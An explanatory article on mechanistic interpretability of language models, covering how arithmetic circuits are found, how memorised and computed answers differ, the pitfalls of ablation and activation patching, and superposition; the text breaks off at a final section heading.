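# How capabilities share circuitry inside neural networks, and how to tell computed answers from memorised ones

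## What a circuit is, and what it means for an answer to be memorised

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next piece of text. Its behaviour comes from its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts until the predictions fit the training data. Engineers design the architecture and choose the data, but they do not write a program for each skill, and the finished network has no separate compartment for arithmetic, capital cities or grammar. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability examine a network's weights and internal activity to work out how it produces its outputs. Two related questions in the field are which parts of a network serve which skills, and whether the network worked out a given answer or retrieved a stored one.

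Arithmetic is the usual test case, because a network could get 95 for 36+59 by either computing or recalling it, and the output would look the same. Most of the detailed evidence comes from open models with about 1 to 8 billion parameters (individual weights) and from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. It is still unclear whether the frontier systems of late 2026 do arithmetic the same way.

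### One forward pass on "36+59="

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text as tokens, such as words, fragments of words and symbols. A forward pass is one run of a transformer from input text to next-token probabilities. Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, has a single token for every whole number below 1,000, so "36+59=" becomes four tokens: 36, +, 59 and =. The token for 36 doesn't show that the number ends in 6, so the network has to learn that during training.

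An embedding step turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers whose length runs from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, introduced the picture of the next steps that much later work adopts. Each token position has one running vector, the residual stream. Every layer reads from it, computes something and adds the result back in. If $h_i^{l}$ is the stream at position $i$ after layer $l$, then

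$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + m_i^{l}$$

where $a_i^{l}$ comes from the layer's attention heads and $m_i^{l}$ from its MLP block. Layers only ever add, so whatever an early layer puts into the stream stays available to all the later ones, unless one of them adds its negative.

An attention head moves information between positions. It takes part of the stream at one token and adds it to the stream at another. Each layer has several heads, which run in parallel, and their outputs sum. An MLP block (the letters stand for multi-layer perceptron) works within a single position, through hidden units, the neurons:

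$$m = \sum_n z_n v_n$$

Here $z_n$ is the activation of neuron $n$, a number that depends on the stream's current contents, and $v_n$ is a fixed vector that the neuron scales by its activation and adds to the stream. A block typically has about four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

After the last layer, an unembedding step converts the stream at the final position into a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A normalising step then converts the scores into probabilities. Since the stream is a sum, the logit for "95" is also a sum, up to a rescaling, with one term for each head and each MLP block and one for the original embedding, so researchers can ask how much a single part of the network contributed to an answer.

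Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, traced how Llama-3-8B processes prompts of this form. The first MLP block matters at the positions of the two numbers and the operator. A few attention heads then copy information from those positions to the equals sign, where the model makes its prediction. There, the MLP blocks from layer 16 on, in the second half of the network, raise the score of the correct token. Simple linear classifiers trained to recover the answer from the stream did so with high accuracy only at the equals sign and only from layer 16 on. Before that layer, the network has information about the numbers and the operator, but the sum is not yet in an easily readable form.

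### Components, neurons, features, circuits

Researchers divide a transformer into units of different sizes, such as components and neurons. A component is an attention head or a whole MLP block. The models studied in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) have 2 to 4 billion parameters. They contain between 234 components (Gemma 2 2B) and 1,188 (Qwen3 4B), and between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons.

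A component plays many unrelated roles, and a single neuron typically responds to several unrelated things. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) attributes this partly to superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. A feature is a direction in activation space that stands for something, such as "the sum ends in 5". To find features, the Anthropic team trained a second network, in which only a few units are active at once, to imitate the MLP blocks of Claude 3.5 Haiku. On the prompt "calc: 36+59=" they found units for a number ending in 6, a number ending in 9, and a sum ending in 5.

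These units belong to the imitation of Haiku, so any claim about Haiku needs to be checked on Haiku itself. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) concede in a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, that the notion of a feature "remains fuzzy", and report satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

A circuit is a small set of components, such as neurons or features, together with their connections, that is causally responsible for a behaviour. A neuron might fire on every prompt that contains a number and still have no influence on the answer, so researchers require a proposed circuit to be both necessary and sufficient for the behaviour. It is necessary if disabling it makes the behaviour fail, so that "36+59=" no longer yields 95. It is sufficient if the model still produces 95 when everything else is disabled. A circuit that meets both requirements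 need not serve addition only, and one attention head can belong to the circuits of many tasks.

### What "hardcoded" means for a network

In ordinary programming, a hardcoded value is one that a programmer typed in. In a language model, a "hardcoded" answer is a mapping learned through training, which adjusts the weights until, for example, "36+59=" leads to 95. Lindsey and colleagues compare researchers studying these models to biologists, because a simple training algorithm designed by people produces complicated mechanisms that nobody designed.

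The circuits discussed here produce an answer within a single forward pass. When a model uses a calculator, it outputs a request, separate software does the sum, and the result returns to the model as further input, so the weights only need to supply the request. A model that writes out each carry spreads the sum over many forward passes, each of which does only a small part. Hard-coded answers in software written by a model are also a separate matter. A model might write a function that returns 95 whenever its inputs are 36 and 59, without adding anything. That shortcut is in the program text, where a reviewer can find it, and is no evidence about how the model itself adds.

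### From recitation to algorithm

"Retrieved" and "computed" are the ends of a range, and 95 could come from anywhere along it.

| What the weights hold | How 95 comes out | What else it covers |
|---|---|---|
| A passage of text (verbatim recitation) | The passage contained "36+59=95" and continues as before | Nothing |
| A stored fact | The pair 36 and 59 leads to 95, whatever the wording | The same sum in other phrasings |
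| A table of whole questions | One entry of many matches the pair | Every pair that has an entry |
| A table over parts of a question | 6 and 9 give a final 5; other steps supply the tens | Every sum with those parts |
| A set of heuristics | Many partial rules each favour some answers, and 95 gets the most support | Most sums in the range the rules cover |
| A general algorithm | A fixed procedure works through the digits | Numbers of any length |

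Definitions of memorisation differ mostly in how far down this table they extend. The prominent definition, according to *Learned or Memorized?* (2026), a study of models that write code, is exact reproduction of training text, which researchers can test for directly. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) gave 64 tokens of a training document to OLMo-2 7B, an open model with public training data, and checked whether it produced the next 48.

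But exact reproduction is too narrow a definition of memorisation for questions and answers. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on language models, describes work suggesting that models also piece memories together from passages that overlap or nearly match. For the tests, then, a memorised answer is an output that the network retrieves because the question, or a near copy of it, was in the training data.

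Cases between the two extremes are harder to label. Merullo and colleagues point out that "Paris is the capital of France" is memorised because it is one specific piece of information, yet general because it does not depend on any particular training sentence. They also place arithmetic in between, since a model may produce a new result from remembered rules and basic facts. In Llama-3-8B, Nikankin and colleagues found neurons that each apply a heuristic, a partial rule such as "favour answers between 150 and 180". They similarly placed the combination of these heuristics "somewhere in the middle" between an algorithm and memorisation.

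Small transformers built for the purpose can learn general algorithms. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, analysed a one-layer model trained on addition and found that it splits the task into parallel streams, one per digit. The model still had high error on one rare kind of input. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, later verified an addition model completely, including edge cases. These results show what the architecture can learn, but they are weak evidence about what a general-purpose model learns from web text.

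### Counting the entries

A table that stores a separate answer for each sum of two whole numbers from 0 to 99 needs 100 × 100 = 10,000 entries. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) tested three open models on all 10,000 sums. Llama-3.1-8B got 98.0% right, GPT-J (6 billion parameters) 80.5% and Pythia-6.9B 77.2%. The scores alone don't show whether the models computed or memorised the answers, because networks of this size could plausibly hold 10,000 entries, and a table with a fifth of its entries missing would also score about 80%.

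A table of digit pairs needs only 10 × 10 = 100 entries. Add a rule for carrying, and it serves numbers of any length. Write $a_i$ and $b_i$ for the digits in column $i$, counting from the right, and $c_i$ for the carry into that column, with $c_0 = 0$. The answer's digit is

$$s_i = (a_i + b_i + c_i) \bmod 10$$

and the next carry $c_{i+1}$ is 1 if $a_i + b_i + c_i$ is at least 10, and otherwise 0. For 36+59, the entry for 6 and 9 is 15, so the last digit is 5 and the carry is 1. The entry for 3 and 5 is 8, the carry makes it 9, and the answer is 95.

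For numbers of up to $k$ digits, the table of whole questions has $10^{2k}$ entries: a million at three digits, and a million million at six, which is more than a hundred entries for every parameter in an 8-billion-parameter model. The table of digit pairs stays at 100. (Using the fact that $a+b = b+a$ roughly halves both tables and leaves the comparison as it was.)

Lookup can therefore be a step inside an algorithm, as seems to happen in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Ameisen and colleagues found a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and that pushes the output towards answers ending in 5. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model has memorised the addition table for one-digit numbers, as many people have, though the rest of its method is not column addition. Whether an answer counts as memorised or computed depends on the level being described. The answer 95 is memorised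 at the level of the digit pair, but not at the level of the whole question.

Conversely, a model can compute the correct answer internally and still output a memorised one. *Reason to Rote* (2025) describes models that had learned deliberately wrong answers to some four-digit sums, but whose internal states still contained the correct ones.

### What separates the cases

One sign that a model does more than retrieve whole answers is that it succeeds on inputs that cannot have been in its training data. There are nearly $10^{20}$ pairs of ten-digit numbers, far more than any training set could contain, so a random pair is almost certainly new. The test is useless for sums of two numbers below 100, since web text very probably contains all 10,000 of them many times over. But much of the circuit research uses this range, because the numbers and the answer each fit into one token.

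Success on new inputs also comes in degrees. *Too Big to Think* (2025) reports a small model that solved unseen single-digit problems such as 5+7 perfectly, but did so by filling gaps in a small table without having learned to add. When the inputs ranged up to 19, its accuracy was 0% on addition and 4.75% on subtraction.

The other sign that an answer was computed is that it depends causally on the right intermediate quantities. If the model had memorised 95 as the answer to the whole question, it would not use a separate "ends in 6" feature to reach it, and suppressing such a feature should not change the last digit in an orderly way. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the "ends in 6" features in Haiku, the model answered 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit became that of 9+9. When they suppressed "ends in 9", the same logic predicted 92, but the model answered 91.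 The model therefore seems to handle the last digit separately from the rough size of the sum, but the exact replacement digits are less reliable evidence.

An experimenter also has to guess which quantities to look for. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that when Llama-3.1-8B is asked for the month six months after August, it first computes the ordinary sum, 8 + 6 = 14, and then maps 14 to February. A network might plausibly have counted around a circle of twelve instead, and an experimenter who tested only for that would have missed the computation.

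Finding an intermediate step does not rule out that the model also retrieves the answer directly. Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with Austin. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced its internal features for Texas with those for California, it answered Sacramento, which shows that it was using Texas as an intermediate step. In the same analysis, they also found a parallel shortcut that bypassed this step.

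## Ablation and activation patching: how they work and how they mislead

When researchers swapped Texas for California inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, they performed an intervention, changing an internal state and observing the output. Nearly every causal claim about circuits relies on interventions like this. Ablation removes what one part of a network contributes, while activation patching replaces it with what the same part produced on a different prompt. Both are easy to run on an open model, where an experimenter can overwrite any number in the middle of a forward pass, but their results are easy to misread.

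### Ablation

An ablation compares two runs. First the model processes a set of prompts normally. Then the experimenter runs the same prompts again, overwrites the output of one component, and lets the later layers work with the altered residual stream. The component's importance for the task is the gap

$$\Delta = \text{loss with the component replaced} - \text{loss of the intact model}$$

where the loss measures how far the predictions are from the right answers, or from the intact model's own predictions.

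The result depends heavily on the replacement value. Suppose the component is an attention head that copies the first number in "36+59=" to the equals sign.

| Ablation | What replaces the head's output | Question the result answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | A vector of zeros | What happens if the head adds nothing to the stream? |
| Mean | The head's average output over many sums | What happens if its output stops varying with the prompt? |
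| Resampled | Its output on a random other sum, such as "12+47=" | What happens if it supplies information about the wrong prompt? |
| Counterfactual | Its output on a matched prompt, such as "31+59=" | How much depends on the one detail that differs? |
| Optimal | The single constant vector that does the least damage | How well can the rest of the model do without the head's information? |

Setting the head's output to zero is not a neutral change, because zero has no special meaning inside a transformer. The output might consist of a large part that is the same on every prompt and a small part that encodes the number. The later layers learned to work with both, and zeroing removes both. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of damage. Deletion is the loss of information about the current prompt, which the experimenter wants to measure. Spoofing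 is the harm done by the replacement value itself. That value can make the later layers process the prompt as if it were a different one, or it can conflict with the rest of the stream and produce a combination that never occurred in training.

Zeroing is especially prone to the second kind of spoofing. A transformer rescales the stream according to its overall size before the unembedding step and before most layers. Rushing and Nanda (2024) found in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* that zeroing a head can change that size considerably. Zeroing one head of Pythia-160M sometimes raised the correct token's score, even though the head had been pushing that score up. The documentation of *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the networks that score language models' answers, describes zero ablation as out of distribution by construction.

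Li and Janson propose optimal ablation, which keeps spoofing as low as a fixed replacement can. They use gradient descent, starting from the mean, to search for the constant that gives the smallest $\Delta$. No replacement that ignores the prompt can do better than this constant, because it must be either a constant or a random draw among constants, and random draws do at least as much damage on average as the best constant. If another prompt-independent method gives a larger $\Delta$, the excess over this minimum is therefore spoofing.

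They measured the gap under optimal ablation in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, a standard task. The model reads that Mary and John went to a store and that Mary gave an apple to someone, and it has to name that person as "John". For the median component, the gap under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the gap under zero ablation, 17.7% of that under resampling and 33.0% of that under mean ablation. So at least 88.9% of the median component's apparent importance under zero ablation came from inserting zeros. Zero ablation also ranked components differently. Its importance scores had a rank correlation of 0.590 with those from counterfactual ablation, compared with 0.907 for optimal ablation.

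This example covers only one small model and one task, and zero ablation does not always mislead. Li and Subramani zeroed whole circuits in models of 2 to 4 billion parameters, repeated the experiments with mean ablation, and reached the same conclusions. But an importance score from zero ablation is weak evidence without a second method to check it.

### Activation patching

Activation patching needs two prompts that differ in a chosen detail. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, set out the procedure as three runs, which look like this for a sum:

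1. In the clean run, the model processes "36+59=", and the experimenter saves its activations. The right answer is 95.
2. In the corrupted run, it processes "36+52=", for which the right answer is 88.
3. In the patched run, it processes "36+52=" again, but the experimenter overwrites one activation with the value saved from the clean run.

If the patched model now leans towards 95, the copied activation carried something that distinguishes the two sums. The usual measure is the logit difference, here the logit of 95 minus the logit of 88. Say it is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 2.5 in the patched run. The normalised recovery is

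$$\frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}} = \frac{2.5 - (-2)}{4 - (-2)} = \frac{4.5}{6} = 0.75$$

A recovery of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it completely restored the clean preference. Recovery can rise above 1 if the patch overshoots, or fall below 0 if it moves the preference further from the clean one.

The 0.75 could be misleading even here. Suppose the corrupted logits were 10 for 95 and 12 for 88, and that after the patch they were 10 and 7.5. The logit difference is 2.5, as before, but the patch only lowered the logit for 88 and did not raise the logit for 95. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) warns about this false positive and recommends checking the individual logits as well as their difference.

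They also stress that patching traces only the difference between the two prompts. Patching between "36+59=" and "36+52=" finds parts that handle the second number but misses those that recognise a plus sign or register that the answer should be a number, since those do the same thing in both runs. To find where the model represents the operator, the experimenter would have to change the plus to a minus. This selectivity is the main advantage over zeroing, which disturbs everything a component carries at once, but it also means that a component with no patching effect may still be essential to the task.

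### Why the direction matters

Copying clean activations into a corrupted run, as above, is called denoising. It tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising instead copies corrupted activations into a clean run, to test whether an activation is necessary to maintain the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda use two imaginary circuits to show that these are different experiments.

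Suppose a unit raises the scores of answers ending in 5 only when it receives both "ends in 6" and "ends in 9", and the corrupted prompt changes both last digits. Noising either signal breaks the behaviour, but denoising only one restores nothing because the other is still wrong. An experimenter who only denoised would therefore miss both inputs. The reverse happens when two attention heads each deliver the same number to the equals sign and either one is enough. Denoising one head restores the answer, but an experimenter who only noised would miss both heads, because when one is noised the other still delivers the number.

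Successful denoising is also a weaker result than the word "sufficient" suggests. An activation from layer 20 of a clean run already reflects the computation in all the clean layers below it. Copying the entire final residual stream at the equals sign restores the clean answer by construction, so it does not show where the model computed the sum. Denoising identifies a cross-section of the circuit, a set of points through which the relevant information passes.

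To show that a whole circuit is sufficient, the researcher noises or ablates every component outside the proposed circuit and checks that the model still answers correctly on prompts that vary everything the circuit supposedly handles. Passing this test doesn't show that the circuit is the smallest one that works. It is easier to test whether the circuit is necessary, by ablating the circuit itself, but that result needs a control.

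### Narrower patches and cheaper estimates

An ordinary patch changes everything downstream of it, while path patching lets the change reach only one chosen later component. This separates two cases that look the same under ordinary patching. In the first, head A passes a signal to head B, which raises the score for 95. In the second, A raises the score directly, and B only amplifies or dampens the result. Patching only the direct path from A to the output changes the score in the second case but not in the first.

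Cost is the other practical limit. Patching each component separately takes one forward pass per component: more than a thousand passes for Qwen3 4B, and hundreds of thousands for its individual neurons. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from a gradient, the rate at which the output measure $M$ responds to small changes in each activation $h$:

$$\Delta M \approx (h_{\text{corrupted}} - h_{\text{clean}}) \cdot \frac{\partial M}{\partial h}$$

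The estimate can be badly wrong because it assumes that the gradient stays the same between the clean and corrupted activations. For example, a unit might have an activation of 4 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and its contribution to the logit difference might equal its activation up to 1 and stay at 1 above that. Patching in the corrupted value lowers the logit difference by 1, but the gradient at an activation of 4 is zero, so the estimated effect is zero.

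EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients) reduces this error by averaging the gradient over several points on the straight line between the corrupted and clean inputs. In the example, if the activation moves in step with the input, the gradient is 1 along a quarter of the line and 0 along the rest. It averages 0.25, and 0.25 × −4 gives the correct −1. RelP (relevance patching) keeps the activation difference but replaces the gradient with a relevance score, which it passes backwards through the network so that each layer preserves the total. It needs only one backward pass. Li and Subramani used both methods, and the two often select different circuits for the same task. Neither method changes an activation, so the scores only predict the effects of interventions, and a researcher has to confirm the selected circuit by real ablation or patching.

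The narrowest patches replace part of a vector. A head or a stream position carries many features at once, so copying the whole activation moves all of them. Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for a small set of directions that carry one quantity, and patches only those. Let $R$ be a matrix whose $k$ columns are perpendicular directions of length 1. If $h_o$ is the activation on the original prompt and $h_c$ is the one on the other prompt, the patched activation is

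$$h = h_o + R\,(R^{\top} h_c - R^{\top} h_o)$$

The term in brackets is the difference between the two prompts along the chosen directions. Everything perpendicular to them keeps its original value.

To train $R$, the experimenter first states a hypothesis about the computation and uses it to predict the result of each swap. When Feucht and colleagues looked for the input month in Llama-3.1-8B, they patched from "six months after October" into "two months after April". If the directions hold the input month and nothing else, the model should now answer December, two months after October. Training adjusts $R$, with the model's weights fixed, to make the patched outputs match such predictions. The score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of held-out swaps that produce the predicted output. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes DAS as a supervised technique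 and describes it as rotating the activation space and keeping the first $k$ coordinates, where the experimenter chooses $k$.

### Reading activations without changing them

Ablation and all forms of patching are causal methods, because the experimenter changes something and measures the effect. With two other common tools, the experimenter only observes the network without changing it.

The logit lens applies the model's own unembedding step to an intermediate state, as though the remaining layers did not exist. In the models that McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied, that means

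$$\text{logits at layer } l = \mathrm{RMSNorm}(z^{l})\, W_U$$

where $z^{l}$ is the stream after layer $l$, RMSNorm is the rescaling step and $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix. On "36+59=", the lens might put 95 first from some middle layer onwards. That would show that the stream already points towards 95, but it would leave open how the model got there and whether later layers rely on that part of the stream.

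When the lens is applied to a single layer's output, with the rescaling factor held fixed, it closely approximates the layer's direct effect. The direct effect is how much the final logit would change if the experimenter removed that output and kept every other component's output the same. The lens omits the layer's effect through later layers, which for early layers can be nearly all of the effect.

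A linear probe is a simple classifier or regression trained to predict some quantity, such as the last digit of a sum, from an activation. Nikankin and colleagues used such classifiers on Llama-3-8B. A successful probe shows that the information is present in an easily readable form, but not that any later component uses it. Feucht and colleagues therefore also shifted the activation along their probe's directions to encode a different sum. The outputs moved towards the new sum, though the researchers had to scale the change up tenfold. They take this as a hint that these features alone may not fully override the later computation.

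### Later layers can compensate

An ablation can fail to show an effect because the rest of the network makes up for the missing part. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect after finding it in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 factual prompts. Removing a layer should do at least as much damage as losing its direct effect on the output, because the layers that depend on it also lose the input it gave them. For most prompts and layers, the damage was smaller. In one example, when they ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed more to the answer.

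A second mechanism involved the late MLP blocks, which normally lower the logit of the model's top-ranked token and lower it less when an earlier layer stops raising it. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later block responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two mechanisms together restored about 70% of the lost logit. This happened even though the model was trained without dropout, which researchers had earlier suspected as the cause because it randomly switches units off during training and so rewards redundancy.

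Rushing and Nanda extended the finding to single attention heads in several model families, using ordinary training text instead of a special set of prompts. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair varied greatly from one token to the next, and in some cases the model did better without the head.

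Part of the repair comes from rescaling rather than from backup parts. Taking out a head usually shrinks the stream, so the rescaling step divides by a smaller number and enlarges everything that remains. Suppose the correct token's logit was 20, of which the head contributed 0.5, and the ratio of old to new scale is 1.02. The logit becomes 1.02 × (20 − 0.5) = 19.89, a fall of only 0.11 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but caution that this figure is a rough indication. They had first assumed that the models were repairing themselves purposefully, but came to think that more of the phenomenon might be a side effect of pushing the network into unfamiliar states.

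They reply that ablation is still useful because compensation is usually partial. Circuit researchers mostly need to know whether a component belongs in the circuit, and a few components matter so much more than the rest that ablation identifies them even when it greatly underestimates their effect. It is less reliable for borderline components. Avoiding zero ablation, holding the rescaling factor fixed and patching single paths all reduce the problem. Even so, if the model still outputs 95 after a component is removed, that component may have been producing the 95 in the intact model.

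### A subspace patch can work for the wrong reason

The opposite error occurs when a patch changes the output through a route the model does not normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed how this can happen when the experimenter patches along a single direction.

An activation with two coordinates is enough to see it. The first coordinate differs between the two prompts, but no later layer reads it. The second could change the output, but it is zero on both prompts, so it ordinarily does nothing. Let the source activation be $h_c = (1, 0)$ and the original one $h_o = (-1, 0)$. Patching along the first coordinate has no effect on the output, and patching along the second changes nothing, since the two prompts agree there. Now patch along the diagonal $u = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$:

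$$h = h_o + u\,(u^{\top}h_c - u^{\top}h_o) = (-1,0) + \sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{(1,1)}{\sqrt{2}} = (0,1)$$

The second coordinate has gone from 0 to 1, and the output changes as though the model had received the other prompt. The diagonal correlates with the prompts only through a coordinate that doesn't affect the output, and it affects the output only through one that the model wasn't otherwise using. The result therefore wrongly suggests that the model stores the difference between the prompts along the diagonal.

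This can easily happen in MLP blocks. A block with four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions compresses its activations to a quarter of their dimensions before adding the result to the stream, so at least three quarters of the activation dimensions have no effect on later layers. On the indirect-object task, DAS found a direction in an MLP layer that seemed to encode the position of the names, although earlier analysis had found that the layer contributed almost nothing to the behaviour. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction for the same information that passed further mechanistic tests, and they argue that patches to the residual stream are less prone to the illusion.

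Wu, Geiger and colleagues, several of whom had helped to develop DAS, object to this definition of an illusion in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They show that intuitive and desirable explanations can also count as illusions under it, and they attribute the cases found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. Makelov and colleagues had noted another reading of the algebra, in which a component contains two directions that both carry the information and normally cancel out. They think this reading is implausible because it would have to hold for nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components, where their results imply that such directions occur.

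The disagreement is partly about what to call an "illusion". Nobody involved disputes the arithmetic, which suggests a check. Researchers can remove the part of the direction that has no effect on later layers, then patch again. In the example above, only the second coordinate would remain, and the effect would vanish.

Another check is to test the learned directions on new material. Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026), in *Test, then Route*, gave three open models rules such as "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise cat", and trained a variant of DAS to find directions that switch the answer. The directions scored 1.00 on held-out dog/cat prompts in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-8B, but worked almost 0% of the time on a different pair of answer words. In Gemma-3-4B, even directions trained on two word pairs failed on fox/owl, scoring 0.01 or below. The method had found directions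 tied to particular words rather than a general switch, and the usual held-out test alone would not have shown this.

### Prompts, measures and cut-offs

Zhang and Nanda tested how much patching results depend on choices that papers often mention only in passing, such as how to corrupt the prompt. Some researchers add random noise to the embeddings of the key words, and others swap in similar words, such as "Colosseum" for "Eiffel Tower". On 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, noise produced a clear peak in the effect of patching MLP layers around layer 16, which matched an influential claim about where such models store facts. The peak was far less visible with swapped words, and across settings the noise peak was two to five times as high.

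They recommend swapping words because this keeps the prompt within the range of inputs the model normally handles, but they do not conclude that the noise results are false. On the indirect-object task, they found signs that noise disrupts the network's normal operation. One early attention head that helps the model on normal prompts appeared harmful under noise, apparently because the noise had destroyed the pattern it responds to. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, swapping words gave sharper results than adding noise.

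The results also depend on how the output is measured. Probability can make a component's contribution look larger or smaller than it is. A component that adds 2 to a token's logit raises its probability from 0.2% to about 1.5%, or from 27% to 73%, depending on what the other components have already contributed. Probability can also miss components that work against the right answer. Accuracy doesn't change until the right answer overtakes the wrong one, so only the component that pushes it ahead appears to matter. Zhang and Nanda, like Heimersheim and Nanda, prefer the logit difference for exploring a network, despite its false positives.

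A researcher who wants a circuit then has to decide where to cut the list. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, cites work by Miller and colleagues (2024), among others, showing that the resulting circuit can be highly sensitive to both the measure and the threshold. Sun keeps a score for every connection instead of including or excluding each one, but the number of circuits found still depends on a threshold. Sun compared Gemma-2-2B's connection scores across 64 kinds of addition problem, defined by the number of digits in each operand. With a similarity threshold of 0.4, all 64 belonged to one family of circuits. At 0.6 there were roughly five families, and as the threshold approached 1, each kind of problem had its own circuit.

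### Controls of equal size

Removing 10% of a network will probably hurt it whichever 10% the experimenter picks. A drop in accuracy after ablating an "addition circuit" is therefore not yet evidence that those components do addition. Li and Subramani compare it with the drop from ablating a random set of components of the same size, drawn from outside the circuit:

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy without the random set} - \text{accuracy without the circuit}}{\text{accuracy of the intact model}}$$

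Suppose a model scores 90% intact, 72% with the random set removed, and 18% with the circuit removed. The circuit's necessity is then (72 − 18)/90 = 0.6. Without the random control, the experimenter would have attributed the full 72-point drop to the circuit, even though removing a random set of the same size causes an 18-point drop.

The random set also needs the same mix of component types as the circuit. In Llama-3.2-3B, MLP blocks are only about 4% of the components but up to 41% of a circuit. A purely random set would consist almost entirely of attention heads, which are much smaller than MLP blocks, so the circuit would look special just because it contains more of the larger components. Li and Subramani therefore match the number of heads and the number of MLP blocks.

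Under this stricter test, current methods do fairly well on some tasks. Across the models that Li and Subramani studied, the circuits for addition, indirect object identification and three multiple-choice tasks had clearly positive necessity at the level of whole components. The circuits for Boolean logic did not, even though they contained largely the same components from one prompt to the next. So a method can return a reproducible circuit whose removal does little more damage than removing a random one.

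Subspace patches need the same kind of control, in this case a change of equal length along a random direction. In Gemma-3-4B, Thavarasa and Sukumar patched along the direction that seemed to encode whether the number was greater than 5, and recovered 0.67 of the logit difference, compared with 0.03 for a random direction. They also counted a switched answer only if "dog" and "cat" together kept at least 30% of the probability, so that a patch that wrecked the output would not count as a success.

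*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, also recommends control patches from unrelated states. It counts a circuit as well supported only when patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement for the circuit preserves it, and the effects carry over to prompts that were not used to find the circuit. Few of the experiments described here meet all four conditions. Thavarasa and Sukumar's answer-switching directions passed the usual test, with a perfect score on held-out prompts of the same kind, but then failed on new words.

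## Why different skills end up in the same weights

Suppose an experimenter ablates one neuron and the model gets worse at both addition and French spelling. The neuron may do part of a computation that both tasks need (reuse), or it may take part in two unrelated computations because superposition has put their features in the same neurons (packing). Ablation gives the same result either way. But if the tasks reuse a computation, training on one can improve the other, whereas tasks that are only packed together share no computation and may interfere with each other.

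### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built a network small enough to show packing completely. Its input is a list $x$ of features. Each feature is 0 with probability $S$, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network has to squeeze the list into a smaller number of dimensions, $h = Wx$, and then reconstruct it:

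$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}Wx + b)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and $b$ holds one adjustable offset, or bias, per feature. Column $W_i$ of the matrix is the direction in which the model stores feature $i$. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error, counting errors on more important features more heavily.

A network with two dimensions for five features stores more of them as the features become sparser. When all the features are always active, it gives the two most important ones perpendicular directions and drops the other three. At 80% sparsity it stores four features, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it stores all five, as the corners of a pentagon.

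Neighbouring corners of a regular pentagon are 72° apart as seen from the centre, and the others are 144° apart. If the directions have length 1, an active feature writes cos 72° ≈ 0.31 onto each neighbour and cos 144° ≈ −0.81 onto each of the other two. When only feature 1 is active, with value 1,

$$W^{\top}Wx = (1,\ 0.31,\ -0.81,\ -0.81,\ 0.31)$$

ReLU removes the negative values, and a bias of −0.31 removes the false signal on the neighbours, leaving (0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0). The output has the right feature active but understates its strength. A network without the ReLU cannot filter out interference this way, and Elhage and colleagues explain that it never gains by storing more features than it has dimensions.

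The filter fails when several features are active together. If features 1 and 3 both have the value 1, the sums before the bias are (0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.5, −0.5), and the output is (0, 0.31, 0, 0, 0). The output wrongly shows feature 2 as active and misses both features that are present. At 90% sparsity, two or more of the five features are active on about 8% of inputs, compared with 26% at 80% sparsity. Packing is therefore worthwhile only when features are rare enough that such collisions do little harm.

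Many features of text are rare in this sense, since most tokens are unrelated to any particular person or topic. Larger networks also have room for far more features per dimension than the pentagon does. A space with $m$ dimensions has only $m$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $m$.

### What happens when one of the two neurons goes

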